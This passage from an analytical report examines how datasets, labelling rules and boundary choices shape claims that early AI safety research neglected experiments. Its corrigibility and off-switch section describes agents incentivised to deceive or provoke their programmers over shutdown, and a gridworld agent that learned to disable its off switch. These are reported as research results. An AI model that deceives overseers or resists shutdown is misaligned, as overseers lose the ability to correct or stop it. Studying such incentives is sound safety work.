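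Juric and colleagues came closest to recording methods. They listed the tools and techniques that appeared most often as keywords, led by machine learning (3,052), classification (2,089) and deep learning (1,910). But keywords don't show whether a paper reports an experiment. "Deep learning" could describe a proof about neural networks, a survey or a training run. The list also includes fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), older techniques that rarely appear in the safety papers discussed so far. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers, with 249. Much of what the queries found was probably applied computing that mentioned interpretability, which is very different from the work that critics of early safety research had in mind.

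In the same paper, Juric and colleagues said they would welcome "more concrete empirical work", including more simulated environments and benchmarks. They named *AI Safety Gridworlds* as an example of experiments on computers. Their view, from the end of the early period, partly resembles the later criticism. However, they did not measure how much of the research was empirical, and they acknowledged that they had not read all the papers they counted.

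Someone could add method labels to one of these lists, as Angrist and colleagues did in economics. Riedel and Deibel's list is probably the best place to start, because it is public and short enough for people to read. Toner and Acharya's clusters would first need irrelevant papers removed, because the labels for the reward-learning clusters would otherwise mostly describe robotics.

### How blog posts reversed a trend

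The choice of which papers to include can reverse a trend as well as change a total. Riedel and Deibel found that the number of technical safety papers fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, and checked whether the fall depended on which papers they counted.

| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
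| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Counting papers from every organisation removed most of the fall. Papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, although Riedel and Deibel's coverage of outsiders was patchy. Including web posts turned the fall into a rise. Riedel and Deibel give figures of 125 for 2019 and 161 for 2020, but their wording leaves unclear whether these count only web posts or all items. The total rises in both cases. If the figures count only posts, adding the formal papers gives 217 items in 2019 and 243 in 2020, a rise of 12%.

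Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall in formal papers:

- Organisations may not yet have reported their latest work.
- Review articles written before 2020 couldn't list papers from 2020.
- Authors may have moved to blog posts or to other organisations.
- The pandemic may have reduced research, since most of the fall came from conference papers. But the number of conference papers on meta safety rose that year.

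They found none of these convincing and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. They also doubted the rise, because a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a paper and they had collected the posts haphazardly.

Whether to count forum posts also affects any measure of how theoretical the early field was. Many forum posts are conceptual, so including them will probably lower the empirical share. It may also change the trend if researchers in some subjects moved to forums earlier than those in others.

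### Testing the database's labels

A label is reproducible if other people who apply the same rule to the same papers reach the same answers. The usual way to score this begins with two measures. If someone tries to pick out the safety papers in a collection, precision (P) is the share of the papers they picked that really are safety papers. Recall (R) is the share of the real safety papers that they picked. The F1 score combines them:

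F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the non-safety papers and average the two scores to get the macro-averaged F1.

Riedel and Deibel's labels became part of a test of this kind. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel co-authored, tested whether language models could replace human research assistants on 11 sorting tasks that people actually needed done. One task was to decide whether each item gathered for the database was research on the safety of transformative AI. Crowdworkers and models both received written instructions and the same 50 labelled examples. Alex and colleagues scored their answers against the database's labels using macro-averaged F1.

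| Who or what did the labelling | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, with examples | 0.656 |
| GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, with examples | 0.612 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.609 |
| AdaBoost, a method that counts words and phrases | 0.556 |
| GPT-3 without examples | 0.362 |
| Always guessing the commoner label | 0.344 |

A coin toss is a fairer baseline for the crowdworkers' score than the 0.344 from always guessing the more common label. Always guessing that label finds every item in its class and none in the other. If the more common class makes up a share p of the items, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) and the other class's is 0, so the average is p/(1 + p). A score of 0.344 means p is about 52%, so the two classes were almost equally common. Tossing a coin for each item would therefore score about 0.50, only 0.11 below the crowdworkers.

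The difference between the crowdworkers' score and GPT-3's may be due to chance. Each crowd label was the most common answer among five workers, and the workers labelled 100 items chosen at random from the test set. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.1, roughly twice the difference. GPT-3's low score without examples is also weak evidence about this label, because it did badly without examples on most other tasks too.

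Alex and colleagues attributed the crowdworkers' difficulty to a lack of expertise in AI safety. They judged that four of the 11 tasks required expertise, and crowdworkers clearly beat GPT-3 on only one of those, a medical task. They thought a test with experts would give a stronger human baseline. If the lack of expertise is the whole explanation, two safety researchers might still agree closely on Riedel and Deibel's labels.

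There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the rule depends on what motivated a paper, which someone who sees only the text often can't know. Second, the rejected items were probably difficult cases. The database's files include papers that Riedel and Deibel found in other people's safety bibliographies and then judged not to qualify. Telling those from accepted papers is harder than telling a paper on alignment from one on speech recognition. A test with randomly chosen AI papers would have produced higher scores but been less informative about the disputed boundary.

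### Agreement beyond chance

F1 suits a test in which one set of labels counts as correct. When two people of equal standing label the same papers, researchers often report the percentage on which they agree. This can be misleading, because two people who label papers at random will also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

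Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if each person labelled papers at random but kept the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement equal to chance gives 0.

Suppose that two readers label 100 papers as follows.

| | Second reader: safety | Second reader: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: safety | 20 | 10 | 30 |
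| First reader: not safety | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 55 = 75 papers, so pₒ is 0.75. The first reader labels 30% of the papers as safety and the second 35%. By chance, both would choose "safety" for 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of the papers, and both would choose "not safety" for 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. So pₑ is 0.56, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

The readers have achieved less than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

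The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose instead that each reader labels five of the 100 papers as safety, and that they choose completely different papers. They still agree on the other 90, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. ETO estimates that only about 2% of AI research is about safety, so two readers of a random sample of AI papers could agree on more than 95% of them while disagreeing about every safety paper.

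### How reliable ETO's labels are

To test how consistently its definition could be applied, ETO had CSET researchers independently label 256 of the papers its staff had already labelled. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO did not report an agreement figure corrected for chance or the proportions needed to calculate one.

ETO's scores for the classifier allow a rough estimate of kappa. On a set of hand-labelled papers, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for safety papers, for an F1 of 76.3%. The macro-averaged F1 was 82.5%, so the F1 for the other papers was 88.7%. These figures imply that about 31% of the papers were safety papers. If the 256 papers had a similar mix, the agreement expected by chance was about 57% and kappa was about 0.4. These readers were analysts, so lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for their disagreement than for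 the crowdworkers'.

The same figures imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the papers, compared with 75% for the CSET researchers. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of papers, but it would not be surprising if the classifier had learned the staff's habits better than other people did. In that case, its scores measure how well it imitates ETO's staff, and 75% is a better guide to how often another informed person would agree with its labels.

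ETO's *How we define AI safety* mentions a 74% threshold for the simple rules, meaning that ETO kept a rule only if at least 74% of the papers it picked out in a development set had the right label. The finished classifier, however, has a precision of 73.1%.

The share of the 45,000 articles that are really about safety could be higher or lower than 73.1%, the classifier's precision on the hand-labelled set. By the calculation above, the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the ordinary papers in that set as safety research. At that rate, it would have labelled at least 13% of all AI research as safety research, but it labelled only about 2%. The ordinary papers in the hand-labelled set must therefore have been much harder to reject than typical AI papers, which is plausible because ETO drew some of the set from safety-related conferences and workshops. To find the actual share, someone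 would have to check a random sample of the articles that the classifier accepted.

Some of ETO's simple rules also used a paper's year of publication as one clue for telling safety work from unrelated research, but ETO doesn't say how. If a rule favoured recent years, the classifier may have learned to accept fewer early papers than their abstracts would justify, and a count of work from 2014 to 2019 could be too low.

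Other researchers can check many of the labels. The full collection of articles is private because of licensing, but CSET has released the classifier's predictions for papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The predictions cover English-language papers published after 2009 that CSET's other classifiers had identified as work on AI, computer vision, language processing or robotics. Someone could read a random sample of the papers from 2014 to 2019 that the classifier labelled as safety research, to measure its precision for those years and get a first estimate of how many are empirical.

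### Margins of error in the citation clusters

Toner and Acharya estimate the share of relevant papers in each cluster with a margin of error of ±10 percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires a sample of at most about 100 papers per cluster. This uncertainty hardly matters for the cluster of 4,406 papers on adversarial examples, 96% of which they judged relevant.

The discrepancy matters more for cluster 24156, the reward-learning cluster that was judged 81% relevant in the main text but 56% in the appendix. Their ranges, 71–91% and 46–66%, don't overlap, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the difference. The papers may have been judged by two different standards, or one of the figures may be a mistake. The two estimates for the smallest reward-learning cluster differ by much less than the margin of error.

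Nobody can repeat the count exactly, because CSET updated its map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya published their results, and the original clusters no longer exist in the same form. Toner and Acharya listed the new map's closest match to each original cluster, but a paper may have moved to a different cluster even though neither its text nor the definition of safety had changed.

### Labelling by language models

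Language models can now label large collections cheaply, as they did in Silva's study of ethics and safety papers. Two models scored how central a concern was to each paper, and their scores agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46 after correction for chance. If Silva used Cohen's formula, these figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 72% of the papers by chance. Even a high kappa would only show that the two models were consistent with each other, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

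ETO uses a language model to find papers on some subjects, such as large language models and chip design, but not AI safety. It first asks the model to summarise each paper in one sentence, including its motivation, problem and methods, and then asks it to classify the summary. A similar pair of prompts might work for separating theoretical from empirical papers, because a person can read the summary and see why the model chose a label. The summary would come only from the title and abstract, though, so papers like the one on debate would still be hard to classify.

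*IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort AI companies' safety papers into categories. A commenter on the LessWrong forum said the model had wrongly labelled two papers as mechanistic interpretability. The researchers replied that they had reviewed the model's labels and changed them where necessary, putting one of the two papers under "safety by design" and the other under "enhancing human feedback". They added that the best category for some papers may not be clear. The commenter also found that the study missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability from the period it covered.

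## How the verdict on neglect changes with the boundary

The effect of each decision is easiest to see on a set of papers small enough to count by hand. The 24 papers used here were picked to illustrate the arithmetic and are not a sample of the field, so the percentages below do not estimate how empirical early safety research was.

Twelve of the papers are risk-motivated, meaning that worry about catastrophe from advanced AI prompted them. The other twelve come from the disputed fields of robustness, verification, interpretability, safe reinforcement learning and fairness. Careful readers might disagree about whether to count all 24 as safety research or only the first twelve.

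### The twelve risk-motivated papers

Six of these papers are theoretical, and three of them are about switching off an agent that has a reason to keep running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and studies the simplest case, a button that shuts the system down. In the paper's model, the agent acts once, its programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for its ordinary work if the programmers don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do.

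Suppose that the ordinary work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can deceive its programmers, which cuts that chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes 1 point off its ordinary work. Its average score then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

| Points for shutting down | Behave normally | Deceive the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
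|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it does best by deceiving its operators, and if shutting down is worth too much, it does best by provoking them into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent always has one of these incentives when the value is low enough or high enough. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives. But they knew of no scoring rule that met all five of their requirements, including that the agent build only successors that also shut down when the button is pressed. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the work in October 2014, three months before the workshop that published it, so either date places the work in the early period.

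Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, in which the robot is unsure what the person wants. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, in which case the person may switch it off. Let U be the plan's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. A person who always chooses correctly will allow the plan only if U is positive. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is therefore

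Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This is never negative. For example, if the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. If the person chose wrongly with a fixed probability q, waiting would be worth 6 − 10q, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch once q passed 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They calculated their graphs from formulas and did not test a robot.

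*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), the paper by Orseau and Armstrong behind DeepMind's "kill switch" announcement, dealt with repeated interruptions. They described a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing from those trips, which gives it an unintended incentive to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its world. They proved that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best next action whatever the robot actually does, still learns the intended task. Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken, needs a small modification to do so.

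The other three theoretical papers are *Logical Induction*, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Embedded Agency*, in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI set out the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The four papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, corrupted rewards, inverse reward design and debate offer both formal results and experiments. The papers on human preferences and the gridworlds are empirical.

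### The twelve disputed papers

None of the disputed papers is purely theoretical. Six are mixed: the three on certified defences, *Reluplex*, *Constrained Policy Optimization* and the paper on equal opportunity by Hardt and colleagues. The other six are empirical, including one that the report has not yet described. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT treated adversarial training as a contest in which an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image and the network's parameters θ are adjusted to limit the damage:

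minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the training error on an image x with the correct label y. The formula defines the goal without proving that training will reach it. Their claim to have made networks more robust rests on the networks they trained and attacked, so the paper is empirical.

| | Theoretical | Mixed | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-motivated | *Corrigibility*; *Logical Induction*; *Safely Interruptible Agents*; *The Off-Switch Game*; *Embedded Agency*; *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; corrupted rewards; inverse reward design; debate | Human preferences; *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
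| Disputed | None | Raghunathan and colleagues; Wong and Kolter; Cohen and colleagues; *Reluplex*; *Constrained Policy Optimization*; Hardt and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues; Goodfellow and colleagues; Madry and colleagues; the corruption benchmark; Zeiler and Fergus; *Gender Shades* |

A labeller could disagree with some of these codes. For instance, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated exactly how a linear model fails before they tested deep networks, and a strict reader might call that a formal result.

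### How the empirical share moves

Two of the twelve papers in the narrow set, or 17%, are purely empirical. Including all 24 papers and counting the mixed ones as empirical raises the share to 75%. The table also includes the removal test from the labelling procedure, which checks whether a paper's main claim survives without its experiments or without its proofs.

| How the mixed papers count | Risk-motivated papers only | All 24 papers |
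|---|---|---|
| As theoretical | 2 of 12 (17%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Half and half | 4 of 12 (33%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| As empirical | 6 of 12 (50%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Removal test, remaining mixed papers as theoretical | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Removal test, remaining mixed papers as empirical | 3 of 12 (25%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

The removal test leaves no mixed papers in the narrow set. It makes the lava paper empirical and the other three theoretical. In the wide set it also makes the paper by Hardt and colleagues theoretical, because its definitions and proofs don't depend on its credit-score case study. Five papers stay mixed: the three on certified defences, *Reluplex*, and *Constrained Policy Optimization*.

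Empirical papers can be a majority only in the wide set. But the treatment of mixed papers affects the empirical share more than the boundary does. Counting them as empirical instead of theoretical raises the share by 33 percentage points in the narrow set and 42 in the wide one, while widening the boundary raises it by 17 points under the strictest rule and 25 under the loosest.

That balance depends on having picked equal numbers of papers on each side. Suppose there were 120 disputed papers instead of twelve, still half mixed and half empirical. The empirical share would be 47% if mixed papers counted as theoretical and 95% if they counted as empirical. As the number of disputed papers grows, the result depends almost entirely on how they divide between mixed and empirical, and hardly at all on the twelve risk-motivated papers.

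Decisions about single papers also visibly change the shares because the sets are so small. Leaving out the papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Zeiler and Fergus, both first released in 2013, lowers the strict share of the wide set from 33% to 27%. The paper on human preferences might fail the counterfactual test, since companies had their own reasons to learn what people prefer. Without it, one paper in eleven, or 9% of the narrow set, would be purely empirical.

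### Limits that hold for any collection

For T theoretical, M mixed and E empirical papers, the limits described at the start of the report for the empirical share are

E / (T + M + E) and (E + M) / (T + M + E)

The two limits differ by the proportion of mixed papers. If both fall below the chosen threshold for "neglect", the field counts as neglected however the mixed papers are coded. If the threshold lies between the limits, the verdict depends on how those papers are coded.

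Now suppose that a wider boundary admits k more papers, all purely empirical. Empirical papers are a majority under every rule if they outnumber the theoretical and mixed papers together, so that E + k > T + M, or

k > T + M − E

Of the twelve risk-motivated papers, six are theoretical, four are mixed and two are purely empirical, so T + M − E is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. Adding nine mainstream experimental papers would guarantee an empirical majority, however the mixed papers were coded. The twelve disputed papers don't guarantee one because only six are purely empirical. The other six are mixed, and they cancel out the empirical ones under the strictest rule, which doesn't count mixed papers as empirical. T + M − E for all 24 papers is therefore still 8.

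More generally, suppose a share e of the added papers is purely empirical and the rest are mixed. Guaranteeing an empirical majority then takes more than (T + M − E) / (2e − 1) added papers. If e is one half or less, no number of added papers guarantees one.

### The size of the robustness literature

These limits are very low compared with the number of robustness papers available. Riedel and Deibel's core list has about 360 items, so even if all of them were theoretical or mixed, 361 purely empirical papers would outnumber them. Toner and Acharya's cluster on adversarial examples contains 4,406 papers, of which they judged 96%, or about 4,230, relevant. Admitting one in eleven of the relevant papers would be enough if all those admitted were purely empirical. If only three-quarters were, it would take about 720 papers, and if 60% were, about 1,800.

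Nobody has published the real proportion. It is probably well above half, because Toner and Acharya describe the cluster as almost exclusively about creating and defending against adversarial examples, and found much of the testing and verification work in a separate cluster. But an attack paper can contain a theorem, and some certified defences may be in the larger cluster too.

The boundary around robustness makes much less difference to a verdict on 2014 to 2016 than to one on 2017 to 2019. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in the robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, and a sharp rise from about 2017. Their data also run past 2019, and American and Chinese output grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, so many of the 4,406 papers fall outside the early period. Someone who includes robustness will see the field turn sharply towards experiments around 2017, but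 part of that turn will be the growth of one subject. Both of the purely empirical papers among the risk-motivated ones in the example also date from 2017, but the set was hand-picked, so this may not be a trend.

### Why a boundary based on motive favours theory

The decisions about what counts as safety and what counts as empirical are not independent. In the example, all six theoretical papers pass the motivation test, but only four of the ten mixed papers and two of the eight empirical ones do. This pattern comes partly from how the papers were chosen, but there are also reasons to expect it in the real literature.

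One reason some early safety work was theoretical is that the systems people worried about did not exist. Soares and colleagues wrote that it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that corrigibility problems arise only once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. They thought it important to understand the problem before anyone built such a system. On this view there was nothing suitable to experiment on, so a researcher who chose the problem because of its stakes turned to mathematics.

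The gridworld experiments are evidence against the strongest version of that view. Leike and colleagues tested two programs, and one learned to disable its off switch, although it was far too simple to reason about its programmers. This is a much weaker form of the problem, but it shows that some experiments on shutdown were possible by 2017 at the latest.

The researchers' training is another reason. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, describes a change in the 2000s from speculation about the future to more rigorous reasoning using decision theory and Bayesianism (treating beliefs as probabilities to be updated on evidence). It notes that AI research in general was moving the same way. People who entered the field through that work had reason to treat a definition or a theorem as progress.

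A counterfactual test adds to the effect, because it removes experiments that companies wanted anyway and keeps agent foundations.

A wide boundary can also cause the bias. All twelve disputed papers contain experiments or measurements, because safety researchers have mostly disagreed about which machine learning papers belong. But mainstream researchers produced theory too. In a 2020 post, the researcher Andrew Critch listed recent work on agent foundations from three main groups: MIRI, Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke University and Joe Halpern's at Cornell. Someone who admits university papers on image classifiers whatever their motive should consider admitting university papers on decision theory and game theory on the same terms. Adding six of those to the 24 would lower the range for the wide set from 33–75% to 27–60%. A topic test like ETO's requires a direct link to the safe use of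 real systems, so it would admit few of these theory papers and would widen the field mainly on the experimental side.

### A small share, or a small number

People who say that empirical work was neglected may mean that it was a small share of the total, or that there was little of it. The share can fall even when the amount stays the same, for example if the number of theoretical papers doubles and the number of experimental papers doesn't change.

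A claim about share needs a defined collection and a threshold. Among the twelve papers here, purely empirical papers were a minority of risk-motivated work under every rule in the table, though counting mixed papers as empirical makes the numbers of empirical and theoretical papers equal. Purely empirical papers were plausibly a minority in the real literature too, because of the selection effects just described, but nobody has coded that literature by method. The stronger claim that theory was a clear majority depends on coding most mixed papers as theoretical.

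The claim that there were few experiments is easier to settle. It is false for safety research in the broad sense, at least from 2017 on, because there were thousands of robustness papers. Risk-motivated researchers certainly ran few experiments by comparison, but they also wrote few theoretical papers. The claim that they did no machine learning at all is false on any boundary that includes the gridworlds or the work on human preferences.

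In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside rated how neglected research areas were by the number of people working on them. They gave the highest rating to power-averseness, which means training systems not to acquire more power than a task requires, because "just a handful of people" worked on it. They knew of some research on power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, but of no other attempts to make systems averse to power. They also gave the highest rating to models that output only what they hold to be true, and to building moral decision-making into models. It is unlikely that more people were running experiments on these problems in 2016 than in 2022. The claim of neglect is therefore stronger for particular experimental problems than for experiments in general, and counting those problems together with work on adversarial images would hide how few people worked on them.

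### Less than the problem needed

Counting can't settle whether there was less research than the problem required, because that depends on a judgement about need. Andrew Critch made such judgements explicitly in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he rated the neglect of ten areas in 2015 and 2020. He defined neglect by how much technical progress an area had made relative to how much he thought it needed, not by "buzz". He also rated how helpful further contributions to each area would be in preventing catastrophes comparable to human extinction.

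| Area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9/10 | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 7/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Minimising side effects | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
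| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 5/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| Preference learning | 5/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 |

On these ratings, the most theoretical subject was the most neglected in 2015, which is nearly the reverse of the critics' complaint. Critch thought that MIRI, which had a small staff, made about half of the world's progress on agent foundations, and that academic work on it had hardly grown in five years. He thought robustness to changing conditions had never been especially neglected in the history of automation, because companies need it to sell their products. Robustness in reinforcement learning was an exception, though it was less neglected by 2020, partly because safety research had grown.

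The ratings also partly support the critics. Critch rated the neglect of interpretability, which is largely experimental, at 8/10 for 2015, and rated no area below 5/10. He was rating subjects rather than methods, and most of the subjects on his list include experimental work. Between 2015 and 2020 his scores fell by four points each for preference learning and fairness, two each for interpretability and out-of-distribution robustness, and one for agent foundations. If he was right, research in those years did more to close the gaps in several experimental subjects than in the main theoretical one.

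Neglect in this sense is not a reason to want more work in an area. Critch rated agent foundations much less helpful than interpretability, and he thought arbitrary contributions to it could be misused. Concluding from the 9/10 neglect rating that the early field should have done more theory requires a further argument about what that theory would have achieved.

The ratings are Critch's own opinion, formed in 2020 about an earlier year. He called them "entirely subjective" and said he had written with essentially no deference to other researchers. He knew agent foundations better than the other areas and had co-written *Logical Induction*, which may have made the field's unsolved problems more vivid to him. His rating of human-robot interaction also depended on the definition he used. He gave it 5/10 for 2015 because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move towards it, but said he would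 have given it about 4/10 if judging its absolute size.

Paul Christiano disputed the view of robustness behind these scores in a comment on the post. Critch expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough, so progress on robustness would bring the release forward without making the released system safer. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better methods would make released systems more reliable. He also thought many people expected much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem during training. To those people, a system's failure to keep behaving well in new conditions is close to the centre of the problem, and the early shortage of work on it would look more serious than 5/10. Critch replied that he thought reliability dominated release decisions so strongly that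 it was roughly right to treat it as the only factor.

A large literature can also fall short of what a problem needs. Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out in 2022 that, despite thousands of papers on adversarial examples, no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST's handwritten digits.

Theoretical work also fell short. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) still worked from the five requirements in *Corrigibility*. *Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm so far had met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in general, although cooperative inverse reinforcement learning met them in some toy problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem, replacing the button with any request to shut down and requiring obedience only in specified circumstances. The lack of a solution could mean that too few people worked on the theory,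 that the problem is very hard, or that experiments would have guided researchers better, but it doesn't favour any one of these explanations.

### Neglected by whom

Many disagreements arise because people don't say who supposedly neglected the work. Mainstream researchers didn't neglect adversarial examples, and companies had their own reasons to fund work on reliability. The complaint that the whole field of machine learning neglected safety is therefore wrong about robustness, and Critch's remarks on advertising suggest that it is also wrong about preference learning.

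The claim that safety work was neglected is more plausible for problems that had no commercial use at the time, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away. The verdict can also differ within one subject. Critch thought that fairness research in general was not particularly neglected in 2020, but that research on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety was.

The critics described at the start of the report were mostly talking about people who worried about advanced AI. The narrow set is the right one for judging that group, and the thousands of image experiments published by university researchers are no defence. A critic may reasonably say that risk-motivated researchers should have joined in. Someone who thinks others were already doing that work can reply that leaving it to them was a sensible division of labour. Whether that reply succeeds depends on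 whether the mainstream experiments addressed the problems that risk-motivated researchers cared about. Cotra raised this doubt about empirical work in 2022.

### Counting people or money instead of papers

A count of papers gives a two-person proof the same weight as an experiment by a large team. *Safely Interruptible Agents* has two authors, for example, and the gridworlds paper has eight. Weighting the twelve risk-motivated papers by number of authors raises the purely empirical share from 17% to 26%, and the share that is at least partly empirical from 50% to 58%. The six theoretical papers have 22 authors, the four mixed ones 17 and the two empirical ones 14, counting a person once for each paper.

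Author lists measure effort poorly, since one person may have spent a year on a paper and another a week. They also exclude work that never became a paper, which matters for MIRI because by 2020 it did not publish its research by default. Including that work would probably lower the empirical share.

The empirical share of early safety research would be different if measured by spending instead of number of papers. Experiments need computing power and engineers as well as researchers' time, so a typical empirical paper probably cost more than a typical proof, though no published count of early safety research by method gives the amounts. If each of the two purely empirical papers in the narrow set cost c times as much as each of the other ten, the two would account for 2c/(2c + 10) of the spending, which is a majority only if c is greater than five. Someone who thinks funders neglected experiments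 would need spending figures to show it, and a count of papers doesn't provide them.
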